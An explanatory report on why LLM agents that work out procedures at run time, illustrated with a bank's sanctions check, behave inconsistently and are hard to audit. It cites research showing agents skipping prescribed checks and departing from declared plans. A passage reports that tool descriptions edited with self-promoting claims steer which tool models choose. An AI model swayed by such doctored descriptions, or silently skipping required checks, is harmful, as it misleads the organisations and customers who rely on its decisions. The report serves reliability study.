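# The planning gap in LLM agents: why working out a process at run time makes behaviour sensitive to wording and hard to audit

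## What an agent must work out that a fixed procedure states

An LLM agent is software built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that produces text in reply. The model repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result until it stops. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers' questions and write code, and some want them to carry out the routine procedures of banks, hospitals and warehouses. Conventional software does that kind of work by a fixed procedure, a process whose steps, branches and error handling a programmer has written in code before any run. An agent typically starts from a goal or a page of instructions and works out the rest during each run. This makes agents flexible, but two runs on the same case can differ, rewording the instructions can change what the agent does, and nobody can tell what happened in a run by reading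 the code.

Take a task from banking. Before a bank opens an account for a company, it looks up the company's registration, finds out who owns it, checks the names against the official list of people and organisations under financial sanctions, and decides whether to accept the customer. As a program, slightly simplified, the check looks like this:

```python
def check_customer(number):
    try:
        company = retry(get_registration, number)
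        if company is None or company.status != "active":
            return record_decision(number, "refer", "no active registration")

        owners = retry(get_owners, number)
        if not owners:
            return record_decision(number, "refer", "no owners on file")

        names = [company.name] + [o.name for o in owners if o.share > 25]
        for name in names:
            if retry(search_sanctions, name):
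                return record_decision(number, "refer", "possible match: " + name)

        return record_decision(number, "approve", "all checks clear")

    except ToolFailed:
        return record_decision(number, "refer", "a check failed")
```

The helper `retry` calls a tool up to three times and stops with the error `ToolFailed` if all three calls fail. To "refer" a case means to pass it to a person in the compliance team.

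Now suppose the bank hands the same task to an agent, in the kind of paragraph a manager might write:

> Check this company before we open an account for it. Look up its registration, verify who owns it, and make sure nobody involved is on the sanctions list. If everything is in order, approve it; otherwise refer it to compliance.

The agent gets the paragraph, the company's number and the program's four tools (`get_registration`, `get_owners`, `search_sanctions` and `record_decision`). Each tool comes with a short description and a list of its arguments, the values it needs to run. This would probably be enough for a new clerk, but the paragraph leaves out much of what the program specifies, and the agent has to supply it.

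| | In the program | In the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the steps | Registration, owners, sanctions, decision | The order of the sentences suggests one; nothing requires it |
| Tool for each step | A named function on each line | The agent matches "verify who owns it" to a tool description |
| Arguments | The company's number, then its name and the name of every owner with more than 25% | "Nobody involved" leaves open whose names to search, and in what spelling |
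| Meaning of each result | Any match means referral; an empty list means clear | Whether a near match counts, or a company in liquidation is "in order" |
| Response to an error | Three attempts, then referral | No instruction |
| When to stop | At the first `return` | When the agent treats the task as finished |

### The planning gap

The right-hand column shows the planning gap, meaning the details an instruction omits about how to carry it out. The model must fill these in on every run. The phrase is not an established technical term, but researchers have described the same thing in other words. In *One Step at a Time*, a study of agents carrying out written business procedures, Schabert and Peters (2026) observe that a model with the procedure in its instructions must "reinvent the process from text at every invocation". It has to parse the procedure, work out which step comes next, select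 the tool and its parameters, interpret the result, and decide how to proceed.

Most organisations have something more detailed than a manager's paragraph. They have a prescribed procedure, meaning the process they want people to follow, usually written in prose and often called a standard operating procedure (SOP). These documents have gaps too. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026), a collection of more than 2,000 test tasks that includes a "Know Your Business" check much like this one, reproduces a real patient-registration procedure from a Texas university. Steps 4 and 6 both require staff to verify the patient's insurance, but neither explains how, and it is unclear why the check appears twice. Staff who know the work can fill this in from experience, and *SOP-Bench* reports that such omissions are common in business procedures.

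Supplying the missing detail appears to improve accuracy. Schabert and Peters ran one model, DeepSeek V3.2, on several versions of 12 SOP-Bench procedures. With the original prose, the model got 61% of tasks right, and appending information about the tools made almost no difference. Rewriting the procedures to name the exact tool and parameters for each step, give the decision thresholds and cover the edge cases raised the figure to 83%. These additions correspond closely to rows of the table above. The gain probably overstates the effect of filling gaps, though. The researchers also corrected mistakes in four of the procedures as they rewrote them, with the help of pilot runs on the same tasks, and about four points of the 83% came from runs that had skipped most of the prescribed tools.

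### What happens inside a run

The model only produces text. Its prompt is everything it receives at a given moment, which here means the manager's paragraph, the company number, the tool descriptions and whatever has happened so far in the run. The software around the model is the harness. When the model produces a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, the harness runs the function and adds the result to the prompt, and the model produces its next output. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe this as a loop of planning, acting and observing, and treat the loop as what makes a system an agent. (They use "harness" only for the software that runs the loop and call the software that connects the tools a "scaffold"; this report uses "harness" for both.) They also caution that saying an agent "plans"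 means only that its outputs would count as planning if a person produced them, and doesn't imply that the machinery resembles human thought. The same applies to "infers" and "decides".

The recorded sequence of tool calls, arguments, results and messages in one run is its trace. For an invented company, a trace might look like this:

```
1  get_registration(number="C-1042")   -> Ostrel Tools Ltd, active
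2  get_owners(number="C-1042")         -> Ana Moss 60%, Pendrick Holdings Ltd 40%
3  search_sanctions(name="Ana Moss")   -> no matches
4  record_decision(number="C-1042", decision="approve",
                   reason="ownership verified, no sanctions matches")
```

The agent searched for one name where the program would have searched for three. It took "nobody involved" to mean people, so it never looked up Ostrel Tools or Pendrick Holdings, although companies can be under sanctions too. Nothing here looks like a malfunction, because every call succeeded and the reason at the end reads well.

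A different reading of "nobody involved" can instead make the run too long to finish. The program needs at most seven successful calls, because no more than three owners can each hold more than 25%. If an agent takes the phrase to cover every shareholder, and the company has eight, it needs twelve calls: two lookups, nine searches and a decision. Harnesses commonly limit the number of rounds to stop runs going on for ever, and one of the two agents that Nandi and colleagues tested had a limit of ten. At one call per round, that limit would end the run before the agent had recorded a decision.

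A third arrangement, the workflow, lies between the program and the agent. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which code directs the model along predefined paths, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. If a search for "Ana Moss" returned "Anna Moss, born 1961", the bank's program could use a workflow, asking a model whether the two are likely to be the same person and then continuing along its fixed path. The model exercises judgement on that one question, but it cannot skip the search on Pendrick Holdings. Many real systems mix the two kinds of control, as *Workflow vs. Agent*, an article on the Hugging Face site, points out, so it is often more useful to ask which steps the code controls than to label the whole system.

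### Verifying, debugging and auditing

Someone who has to rely on the customer check, in whatever form, has three jobs to do, and they need different things.

Verifying a system means showing, before it is used, that it will behave acceptably. This requires a definition of "acceptable" and a reason to expect the same behaviour on untested cases. The program's structure helps provide that reason. It has five exits, so a tester can write a case for each, and a reader can confirm that every path to approval includes the sanctions search. The agent has no such list of paths, so the tester has to run it many times and generalise from the sample. The tester must also settle questions that don't arise with the program, such as whether it is acceptable to look up the owners before the registration.

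Debugging means finding the cause of a particular failure. It requires the trace and the exact inputs, and it goes much faster if someone can reproduce the failure. In the Ostrel case, the trace shows where the searches are missing but not why. The cause might be the word "nobody", the description of the search tool, or chance. Reid and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes in wording among the known weaknesses of language models. A programmer who found the same fault in code would correct the line that builds the list of names. With an agent, the main remedy is to change the instructions, and according to an opinion piece from the technology publisher O'Reilly, the only way to find out what such a change does is trial and error.

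Auditing means showing afterwards what the system did and whether it was allowed to do it. An auditor needs a complete trace, the version of the prescribed procedure in force that day, and a rule for comparing the two. A correct answer does not show that the system followed the procedure. Even if neither Ostrel Tools nor Pendrick Holdings is under sanctions and approval was the right decision, the bank has still approved a customer without two of the checks it requires. When Schabert and Peters gave four models the Know Your Business procedure as text, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that had called fewer than half of the tools the procedure required.

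Success at verifying an agent, auditing it or predicting its behaviour does not ensure success at the other two. A thousand good test runs are evidence that the agent works, but an auditor cannot use them to find out what happened to a customer last Tuesday. The auditor can learn that from a complete trace of Tuesday's run, though the trace does little to predict what the agent will do on Wednesday.

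### What the freedom buys, and what it should be compared with

The Ostrel case also shows a weakness of the program. Pendrick Holdings owns 40% of the company, so the program searches for that name, finds nothing and approves. It looks up owners only once, so if a sanctioned person owns Pendrick Holdings, it will miss that person every time. An agent has the same tool and can use it again on Pendrick Holdings, even if nobody wrote that step down. Anthropic recommends agents for problems of this general kind, where developers cannot predict how many steps a case will need or write a fixed path for it, and warns that agents' autonomy brings higher costs and compounding errors.

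A programmer could add the missing step, but trusts, partnerships, and foreign registers that use other categories would each need their own branch. Nandi and colleagues call conventional rule-based automation brittle and labour-intensive because someone has to formalise everything by hand. The O'Reilly piece argues that a model can handle rare, low-risk cases for a while, and that developers can log them and write code for the ones that become frequent. That seems reasonable for a late parcel, but an unusual ownership structure is rare and not low-risk, so it is harder for the bank to decide how much to fix in advance.

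A fixed procedure can also be wrong, and being able to check it is of little use if nobody does. Starling, a British online bank, screened its customers automatically against a sanctions list from 2017. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) records that from July 2017 to January 2023 a configuration error restricted the screening to listed people with UK citizenship or residency, who were 39 of the 3,088 people on the list, or about 1.3%. Anyone inspecting the system could in principle have found the error, but Starling had no formal method for testing it, either at launch or later, and no record that anyone had tested it. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, fined the bank about £29 million for this and other failings.

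Apple's sanctions screening failed on a smaller detail. According to *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), a notice from OFAC, the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions, Apple's tool did not match "SIS DOO", the name of a Slovenian software company in Apple's records, with "SIS d.o.o." on the sanctions list. The company's owner was also on the list, and Apple had his full name, but its records listed him as an "account administrator" and the process screened only "developers". Apple took two years to notice. Both mistakes were about arguments, the third row of the table, and programmers and compliance staff made them in advance.

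A fixed procedure can also become wrong while its code stays the same. On 28 January 2026 Britain moved to a single sanctions list and stopped updating the older Consolidated List, according to the UK government's *Moving to a single list for UK sanctions designations, 28 January 2026*. The old search page still works, but OFSI, the Treasury office that ran the old list, warns in a notice there that it covers only designations made up to that date. A program that still searched the old data would keep treating "no matches" as clear. An agent might do the same, but it could act on the notice if it received it with the search result.

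People also depart from prescribed procedures. Starling Bank's written policy was to screen customers against British, EU, UN and American sanctions lists. The FCA found that in practice the bank checked them only against the records of people known to live in the UK or have links to it. When the regulator barred Starling from taking on high-risk customers, nobody told the engineers who had to change the systems about the restriction, and the bank opened more than 54,000 accounts in breach of it. A consultancy that Starling hired listed procedures "not being followed or updated" among the causes.

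So an agent should be compared with the software and staff an organisation actually has, including their faults. But an agent's faults may be harder to repair. Once Starling's staff had found the configuration error, they corrected it within a fortnight, and in two more weeks they had run the corrected check on all 3.5 million existing customers. If an agent searched for the parent company on some runs and not on others, the bank would have no single setting to correct, and it would have to go through the traces to learn which customers it had missed.

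## How the agent picks the next step and the tool for it

The bank's agent can search for the parent company on one run and skip that search on the next because the model has no stored list of steps to follow. The model assigns a probability to each possible next action, and the software around it samples one. Everything in the prompt affects those probabilities.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose the check on Ostrel Tools has reached the list of owners, so the prompt now includes the first two calls and their results. From the whole prompt the model computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The software that runs the model draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the output spells out a complete tool call. The probability of the whole call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so in effect the model gives a probability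 to every call it could make. At the third step they might be these (the numbers are invented):

| Next call | Probability |
|---|---|
| Search the sanctions list for Ana Moss | 0.55 |
| Search the sanctions list for Ostrel Tools Ltd | 0.30 |
| Look up the owners of Pendrick Holdings | 0.10 |
| Anything else, including an immediate decision | 0.05 |

*AutoTool* (Jia and Li, 2026) treats an agent's next action as a draw from a distribution that depends on the goal, the available tools and the latest observation. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a possibly random rule that maps the whole history of calls and results to the next call. The second definition fits the bank's agent better, because its harness sends the whole history back to the model on every turn.

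Let c stand for the instruction and the tool descriptions, a₁, a₂ and so on for the calls, and r₁, r₂ for their results. If each tool always returns the same result for the same call, the probability of a trace is

```
P(trace) = p(a₁ | c) × p(a₂ | c, a₁, r₁) × p(a₃ | c, a₁, r₁, a₂, r₂) × ...
```

where the vertical bar means "given". (If a tool can return different results, each result adds a factor of its own.) The faulty Ostrel trace had four calls: registration, owners, one search, approval. If their probabilities were 0.98, 0.95, 0.55 and 0.40, the trace as a whole would have probability 0.20, and one run in five would approve the company with two of the three searches missing.

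The instruction c appears in every factor, so any word in it can shift every later choice. If the manager wrote "no person or company involved" instead of "nobody involved", the third factor might fall to 0.35 and the fourth to 0.05, which would reduce the probability of the faulty trace to 1.6%. Those few words would make the fault much less likely, but still possible. Adding words can also do harm, because a sentence meant to clarify the last step is already in the prompt at the first step and can change the choice made there. In the program, `search_sanctions` receives only a name, so a sentence about another step can't affect it.

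Developers can reduce randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token. This makes runs more alike, though Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues caution that commercial models can still vary at that setting. Lowering the temperature doesn't make the agent less sensitive to wording, because a small edit can change which token is most probable.

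### How fast two runs part

Suppose two runs on the same case have a 0.95 probability of making the same call at each step, provided they have matched on every earlier step. The probability that they match on all 10 steps of a process is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. For 20 steps, it is about 0.36.

An agreement rate of 0.95 is already hard to reach. The probability that two independent draws match is the sum of the squared probabilities of the options. With two possible calls, the more likely one needs a probability of about 0.974 for the agreement rate to be 0.95. At the step in the table above, two runs would match only about 40% of the time.

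The calculation covers only whether two runs match at every step. It gives every step the same chance of matching and leaves out what happens after the runs first differ. The call at step 3 is part of the prompt at step 4, so a difference at step 3 can affect later steps, and that effect can fade or last. If the steps were independent, two runs of 20 steps would match on 19 of them on average.

Runs that diverge can converge again. If one run searches for Ana Moss and then Ostrel Tools, and another searches in the reverse order, both have the same information after two searches and will probably continue alike. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent that takes extra actions between the steps of its plan and still reaches every step in order.

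Early differences can also determine the outcome. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, studied agents that answer questions by following links in a network of facts, choosing one link at a time. Different methods of choosing the later moves performed equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, but all of them failed when the forced first move was bad but tempting. In the bank's process, the order of the searches matters little, but the run ends once the agent records "approve".

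### Choosing step by step or planning first

The best-known agent design, introduced in *ReAct* (2022), chooses one step at a time. Its central idea is to let the model write out its reasoning between tool calls. This enlarges the set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A written thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it is added to the prompt and so influences later steps. If the agent writes "now I should check the people behind this company", it becomes less likely to search for Pendrick Holdings, even though nobody at the bank used the word "people".

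Researchers dispute how much the written reasoning contributes. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success mainly to the similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task. It also reports that even replacing words in those examples with synonyms affected the results.

The main alternative is for the model to write a whole plan first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which the model lists all the steps, a simpler executor carries them out, and the model plans again if a step fails. In its assessment, ReAct adapts to what it finds but is short-sighted and can get stuck in loops, while planning once is cheaper but leaves a plan that an early failure can invalidate. The designs differ in what the model must still work out during the run:

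| Design | Worked out before the first call | Left for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step (ReAct) | Nothing | Every call, its arguments, and when to stop |
| Plan placed in the prompt of a step-by-step agent | A list of steps | All of the above, and whether to follow the list |
| Plan enforced by the harness | A list of steps | The calls and arguments that carry out each step |
| Plan revised after each step | A first list of steps | The same, and whether the rest of the list still stands |

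Writing a plan first lets the model do some of the inference before the run, but leaves the rest for later. The model cannot yet know that Pendrick Holdings exists, so its plan will contain a line like "search the sanctions list for each owner", and "each owner" leaves much the same gap as "nobody involved". The model also writes a new plan for each run, so the plan itself can vary. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues instead use a conventional planning program to make the overall plan. The program decides that a trip needs a flight and a hotel, and an agent then chooses which ones. Even so, they found that an agent could complete a booking successfully and still break the plan, for example by choosing a time that clashed with the rest of the schedule.

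Agents also depart from plans they have just written. Oota and colleagues tested three models on simulated household tasks, software repair and two sets of web tasks, and checked whether each run carried out its declared steps in order. When the plan was simply part of the prompt, agents followed it in 22% to 45% of runs for most combinations of model and task set. The lowest figure was 12%, in software repair, and the rates were higher on one set of web tasks, at 42% to 68%. Agents were least likely to follow long plans. On the household tasks, one model (Gemma-4-26B) followed about 50% of its plans of four or five steps, but only 5% of those with six or seven. If the chance of slipping were the same at each step, it would have followed roughly 36% of the longer plans, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Perhaps the tasks that needed long plans were also harder. The scoring is also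 rough, since two people who judged a sample of the runs agreed only modestly with the scoring software and with each other.

Enforcing the plan fixes the order of the steps, but it does not reliably improve the result. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the success rates were:

| Design | Household tasks | Web tasks (WebArena) |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 44% | 46% |
| Plan in the prompt | 48% | 47% |
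| Fixed plan, enforced | 56% | 37% |
| Plan revised after each step | 63% | 39% |

Oota and colleagues reached 92% on the household tasks with a design that writes several plans, executes each one and keeps the best outcome. A bank, however, can't record several decisions on a customer and keep the one that turned out best.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared whole plans with step-by-step action under stricter conditions. They wrote 50 tasks, such as stacking blocks or assigning hospital beds, and had a hidden formal model check every action. The best whole-plan configuration solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks, while the best step-by-step agent solved 40%. A step-by-step agent could have written out a full plan and then executed it, so the tasks did not force this gap. Instead, the agents acted on beliefs they rarely checked, looking at the current state before only 7.3% of their actions,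 although their instructions advised them to look when unsure.

These success rates are probably a poor guide to how current agents perform. The researchers deliberately chose older models without training in long reasoning, including GPT-4o, and ran each configuration once. They also ended a run at the first impossible action, which penalises agents that could have recovered from an error message. The habit of acting without looking is still worth testing for, because a bank's tools may not reject a premature decision.

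### How good the plans are

*Scaling LLM Planning* (Kang, 2025) distinguishes three levels of plan quality. A plan is sound if every step can be executed, valid if it also reaches the goal, and optimal if no shorter plan would do. Kang's system, NL2Flow, generated 2,296 small workflow problems in which a model had to combine two to five tools to reach a goal, asking the user for missing information where necessary. On the problems that had a solution, the best model produced sound plans 91% of the time, valid ones 85% and optimal ones 69%. So about one plan in seven failed, and another one in six worked but took unnecessary steps. The problems were easy, since none of the solvable ones needed more than eight steps, but the models tested, Llama 3.1 and its contemporaries, are now old.

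The way the problem was presented also affected the results. Llama-3.3-70B produced valid plans for 77% of all the problems, including unsolvable ones, with a wordy prompt and 60% with a concise one. But the best result on solvable problems came from a different model with the concise prompt, so neither style was always better.

The failures seem to come from working out the steps rather than from misreading the problems, at least for the best model. When Kang asked that model only to translate the problems into a structured format, it included every required element and invented nothing. Passing such translations to a conventional planning program raised the success rate.

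Models seem to be better at listing steps than at identifying which steps depend on which. In *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 scored 67 out of 100 for producing the right steps in a workable order and 52 for the network of dependencies between them. The dependencies determine which steps an agent can safely reorder. The bank's agent can search for three names in any order, but it has to look up who the owners are before it can search for them.

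Models were also poor at noticing that no plan would work. Kang found this weakness in every model tested, and the systems that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues studied recognised an unsolvable task in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). The manager's paragraph includes a fallback ("otherwise refer it to compliance"). Without it, the agent would have to invent its own response when the register has no entry for the company.

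A plan that looks good is weak evidence that the run will succeed. Oota and colleagues had a model rate the household plans from 0 to 3 and compared the ratings with the outcomes. The correlation within each design never exceeded 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was just as weak when the harness forced the agent to follow its plan, so agents abandoning good plans probably doesn't explain the result.

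Wang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the agent's first few choices. They model a step-by-step agent as greedy, meaning it always takes the action with the highest immediate score. To prove that this can go badly wrong, they take any two actions of which the agent prefers the first, and construct a world where the first leads nowhere and the second leads to an arbitrarily large reward. The greedy agent chooses the first and gets nothing. Keeping several candidate paths open doesn't help if the agent ranks them by the same scores, because it can discard the good path before its value becomes visible.

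The researchers tested how often the problem in the proof occurs by setting traps, first moves that scored well but led away from the answer. The greedy agent took the trap 55.6% of the time, made its first mistake at step 1.6 on average, and recovered from a mistake in 5.4% of cases. The researchers' own method, FLARE, simulates several possible continuations before each move, makes one move, and then plans again. It took the trap 17.8% of the time and recovered from a mistake in 29.7% of cases.

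Wang and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is structurally different from planning and that better reasoning will not close the gap, but their own results on the household tasks give some reason for doubt. ReAct solved 61.3% of the tasks, and ReAct with FLARE solved 77.8%. A model trained by trial and error to reason before acting solved 77.4% without any search during the run. With suitable training, the score a model gives an action can already reflect where that action tends to lead. The proof does not assume that scores do this, so it covers the worst case and not necessarily a well-trained agent.

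Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, offer a different explanation for poor beginnings. They use Bayes' rule, which combines a prior expectation with the fit to the evidence:

```
P(response | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | response) × P(response)
```

The last term is the model's general expectation of what responses look like. Human prose differs subtly from the model's own, so a human prompt leaves the model relatively uncertain about which response fits, and the general expectation dominates. The account predicts that this early bias fades as the model's own text accumulates, because the model becomes less uncertain and follows the instruction more closely.

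Their evidence comes from two small models that generated numbers. In one experiment, the models continued a list of random numbers with a known average. When that average was 10, the first number Llama-3.1-8B added averaged −1.9 if the list came from outside and 9.4 if the model had generated the list itself. But the effect disappeared or reversed for some negative averages, and Qwen-2.5-7B showed no clear difference in any of the seven comparisons.

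An agent is in a similar position at its first call, when other people wrote nearly everything in the prompt. It is less certain that the agent would recover as these models did. They could still choose any number after a bad first one, but a bad first move in Wang and colleagues' network determined which facts the agent could still reach. An agent's prompt also keeps filling with tool results, which the model did not write.

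### Choosing between tools

Suppose the bank's developers connect a search tool for Britain's new single sanctions list and forget to remove the tool for the outdated list. The program calls whichever function its code names, but the agent must choose between two tools that appear to do the same job. It can't see the code behind either tool, so it has to choose based on their names, descriptions and argument formats.

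Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how much a tool's description affects its use by offering models two copies of the same tool and editing the description of one. They presented each pair in both orders because order also affects the choice. With neither description edited, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first copy in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. When the edit added a sentence calling the tool the most effective one for the purpose, to be used whenever possible, models used the edited copy more than seven times as often as the original. A combination of edits raised this to more than eleven times. The effect of a given claim varied by model, and adding "actively maintained" led GPT-4.1 to use the edited copy over four times as often as the original, but Qwen2.5-7B less than twice as often.

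Nobody has to write an advertisement for preferences to appear. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, assembled ten groups of five real services that do the same job, such as weather forecasts, and sent each group 100 requests that all five could answer. They measured bias as the share of choices that would have to move to make the distribution even. If one service of five received 60% of the requests and the others 10% each, the measure would be

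```
½ × (|0.60 − 0.20| + 4 × |0.10 − 0.20|) = 0.40
```

The researchers calculated this once for the services and once for the positions in the list, and averaged the two. Six of the seven models scored between 0.33 and 0.38, and the best scored 0.25. A close match in meaning between the request and a tool's description was the best predictor of the choice. Yet in a linear model, all the features they measured together explained less than 40% of the variation.

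Some of the remainder may come from training. When the researchers trained a small model further on text full of references to one service, that service's share of the choices rose from 0.6% to about 12%. A developer could not detect such a preference by reading the prompt.

How a tool's arguments are defined also affects the choice. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) examined tools for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools from many suppliers. They found 78 different sets of arguments among 169 tools named `send_email`. They then changed one field at a time and tested the variants on five models from 2026. When the models chose between two tools, renaming one tool's `to` argument `recipient_id` cut that tool's share of choices to 1–10%, while renaming it `receiver` left the share at 35–51%. This is probably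 because `recipient_id` suggests an identification number, while the requests contained email addresses. The drop disappeared when the field had the same explanation, word for word, in both tools.

The phrasing of the request changed some of these preferences. When the request gave a code repository's owner and name separately, all five models favoured a tool that took them as separate arguments. When it gave them as one path, that preference weakened in four models and reversed in the fifth. When the tools differed only in their names, the models often chose by position. In one two-tool test, all five took the first tool in at least 92% of trials.

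The studies disagree about which field matters most. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) calls description quality the primary determinant of choice among equivalent tools. Blankenstein and colleagues also found that descriptions mattered more than arguments, but for the arguments, they scrambled only the explanations and kept the names and structure. Li and colleagues changed the argument names and structure and found the largest effects there. On this evidence, a developer who wants a tool chosen for the right reasons should check all the text the model receives.

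A clear requirement can override these preferences. When a request required copying in a second recipient and only one tool allowed it, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second. But when that tool also had the misleading `recipient_id`, three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials. The bank's two search tools would be harder to tell apart than these, because the manager's paragraph mentions only "the sanctions list". An outdated or false description can also damage the run, as well as influence the choice of tool.

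As a remedy, Blankenstein and colleagues propose having a small model pick out the tools that can do the job and then having software choose among them at random. The model almost never picked an unsuitable tool, though it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. Random choice is fair to competing suppliers, but it makes runs differ more. A bank would do better to have code pick the same approved tool every time, or to offer the agent only one.

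### Where sequences are predictable

When each tool has a distinct job, the order in which agents use them can be highly regular. Jia and Li recorded 322 runs of a ReAct agent in a simulated science laboratory, with 6,014 tool calls. Without knowledge of the earlier calls, the uncertainty about the next tool was 3.50 bits, equivalent to a choice among about 11 equally likely tools. Knowing the previous tool reduced it to 2.52 bits, or about six tools, and knowing the previous two reduced it to 1.93 bits, or about four. The last figure may be somewhat too low, since many pairs of tools probably occurred only a few times. After `go_to`, the agent used `look_around` 88.7% of the time.

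AutoTool, a system built on this finding, predicts the next tool call from past runs and uses the model only when the prediction is weak or an argument is missing. It cut the cost of running the model by up to 30% and completed a similar share of tasks. In effect, it turns the agent's most regular sequences of calls into something close to a fixed procedure that nobody has written or approved.

These results are compatible with the experiments on tool preferences. A step is uncertain when the agent has near-duplicate tools and predictable when each job has a distinct tool. Real runs contain both kinds of step, so the average agreement per step is not enough to calculate how often whole runs match. Suppose that nine steps out of ten are certain and the other is an even choice between two calls. The average agreement per step is 0.95, but two runs match throughout with probability 0.50, not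 the 0.60 expected if each step independently matched with probability 0.95. Every difference begins at the uncertain step, so a tester knows where to look.

An agent can also call tools in a regular order but give them different arguments. Jia and Li found that when the agent reused argument values from earlier calls, the sources of those values were less regular than the sequence of tools. For the target of the tool `use`, the most common source supplied 44.8% of the values. An agent that searched the sanctions list for "Ana Moss", "A. Moss" and "Moss, Ana" would use the same tools in the same order as the bank's program but never check either company.

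## Testing whether the agent repeats itself

The simplest test of an agent is to give it the same case several times and compare the runs. The bank's program would give the same result each time, at least while the register and the sanctions list stay the same. With an agent, the test shows how much of the behaviour is due to chance. It should come before the other tests, because a tester who rewords an instruction and sees a different result needs to know how often the result would have changed without the rewording.

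### Why identical runs differ

Sampling is the most familiar cause of run-to-run variation. A user can remove it by setting the temperature to zero, but only if the model allows it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, do not offer this setting.

Even at temperature zero the output can change, because of the way computers add. A computer stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result:

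```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6
```

A language model computes the probability of each token by adding up long lists of numbers. If two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digits can decide which one the software picks, and all the later text can then differ.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the changing order of the additions to batching. A provider's server handles requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up the additions. In principle, the bank's agent could approve a company at night and refer it at noon simply because more people were using the server then. The hardware itself is not the cause, because a graphics chip that repeats the same large multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same answer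 every time. Other kinds of chip have the same batching problem, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

The remedy is to rewrite the operations concerned so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different completions with the standard software and only one with the rewritten operations. The rewritten operations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on one task. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the same approach into SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. A bank can use this if it runs an open model on its own machines, but if it rents a model, it depends on whether the provider offers it.

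Tools also add variation, since the register may list a new owner between one run and the next. A tester can remove this variation by replaying recorded results or using simulated tools. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. In live use, the bank can't hold its tools' results constant and wouldn't want to, because it needs to know about the new owner.

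A provider can also change a model, or the software that serves it, without changing the model's name. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compares two OpenAI models on identical tasks with identical visible settings, but cautions that hidden changes by the provider can't be ruled out because the runs took place at different times. A customer renting a model can't prevent such changes, but can rerun a fixed set of cases every week and check whether the results shift.

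A test should usually include the sources of variation that will be present when the agent is in use. If the bank's agent will run on a shared server at temperature 1, testing it at temperature 0 will probably make it look more consistent than it is.

### Counting successes over repeated runs

Suppose the agent handles the Ostrel case ten times and gets it right eight times. Its success rate is 0.80, but the bank might want to know the chance that three runs would all succeed. This is pass^3, and in general pass^k is the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate is

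```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 56/120, or 0.47. (Cubing 0.80 gives 0.51, which is a little too high on average, because lucky samples raise the cube by more than unlucky ones lower it.)

A more lenient measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k runs. Only two of the ten runs failed, so any three include a success and pass@3 is 1, compared with 0.47 for pass^3. pass@k suits a programmer who can try three versions of some code and keep the one that works. pass^k suits the bank better because its decisions take effect as soon as the agent records them. The bank checks each customer only once, but many customers present much the same problem, and pass^k estimates the chance that k of them in a row get the right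 treatment.

An average success rate can't show whether failures are spread over all the cases or concentrated in a few. Imagine two agents that each handle 100 cases, many times over:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of success | Always right on 80 cases, always wrong on 20 | Right on 80% of runs in every case |
| pass^1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |

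The last row is a measure from Rabanser and colleagues. For a task with success rate p, it is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail and 0 if they split evenly. Agent A's failures are much easier for the bank to manage. Once the bank finds out what the 20 bad cases have in common, it can send similar cases to staff, whereas agent B could fail on any case.

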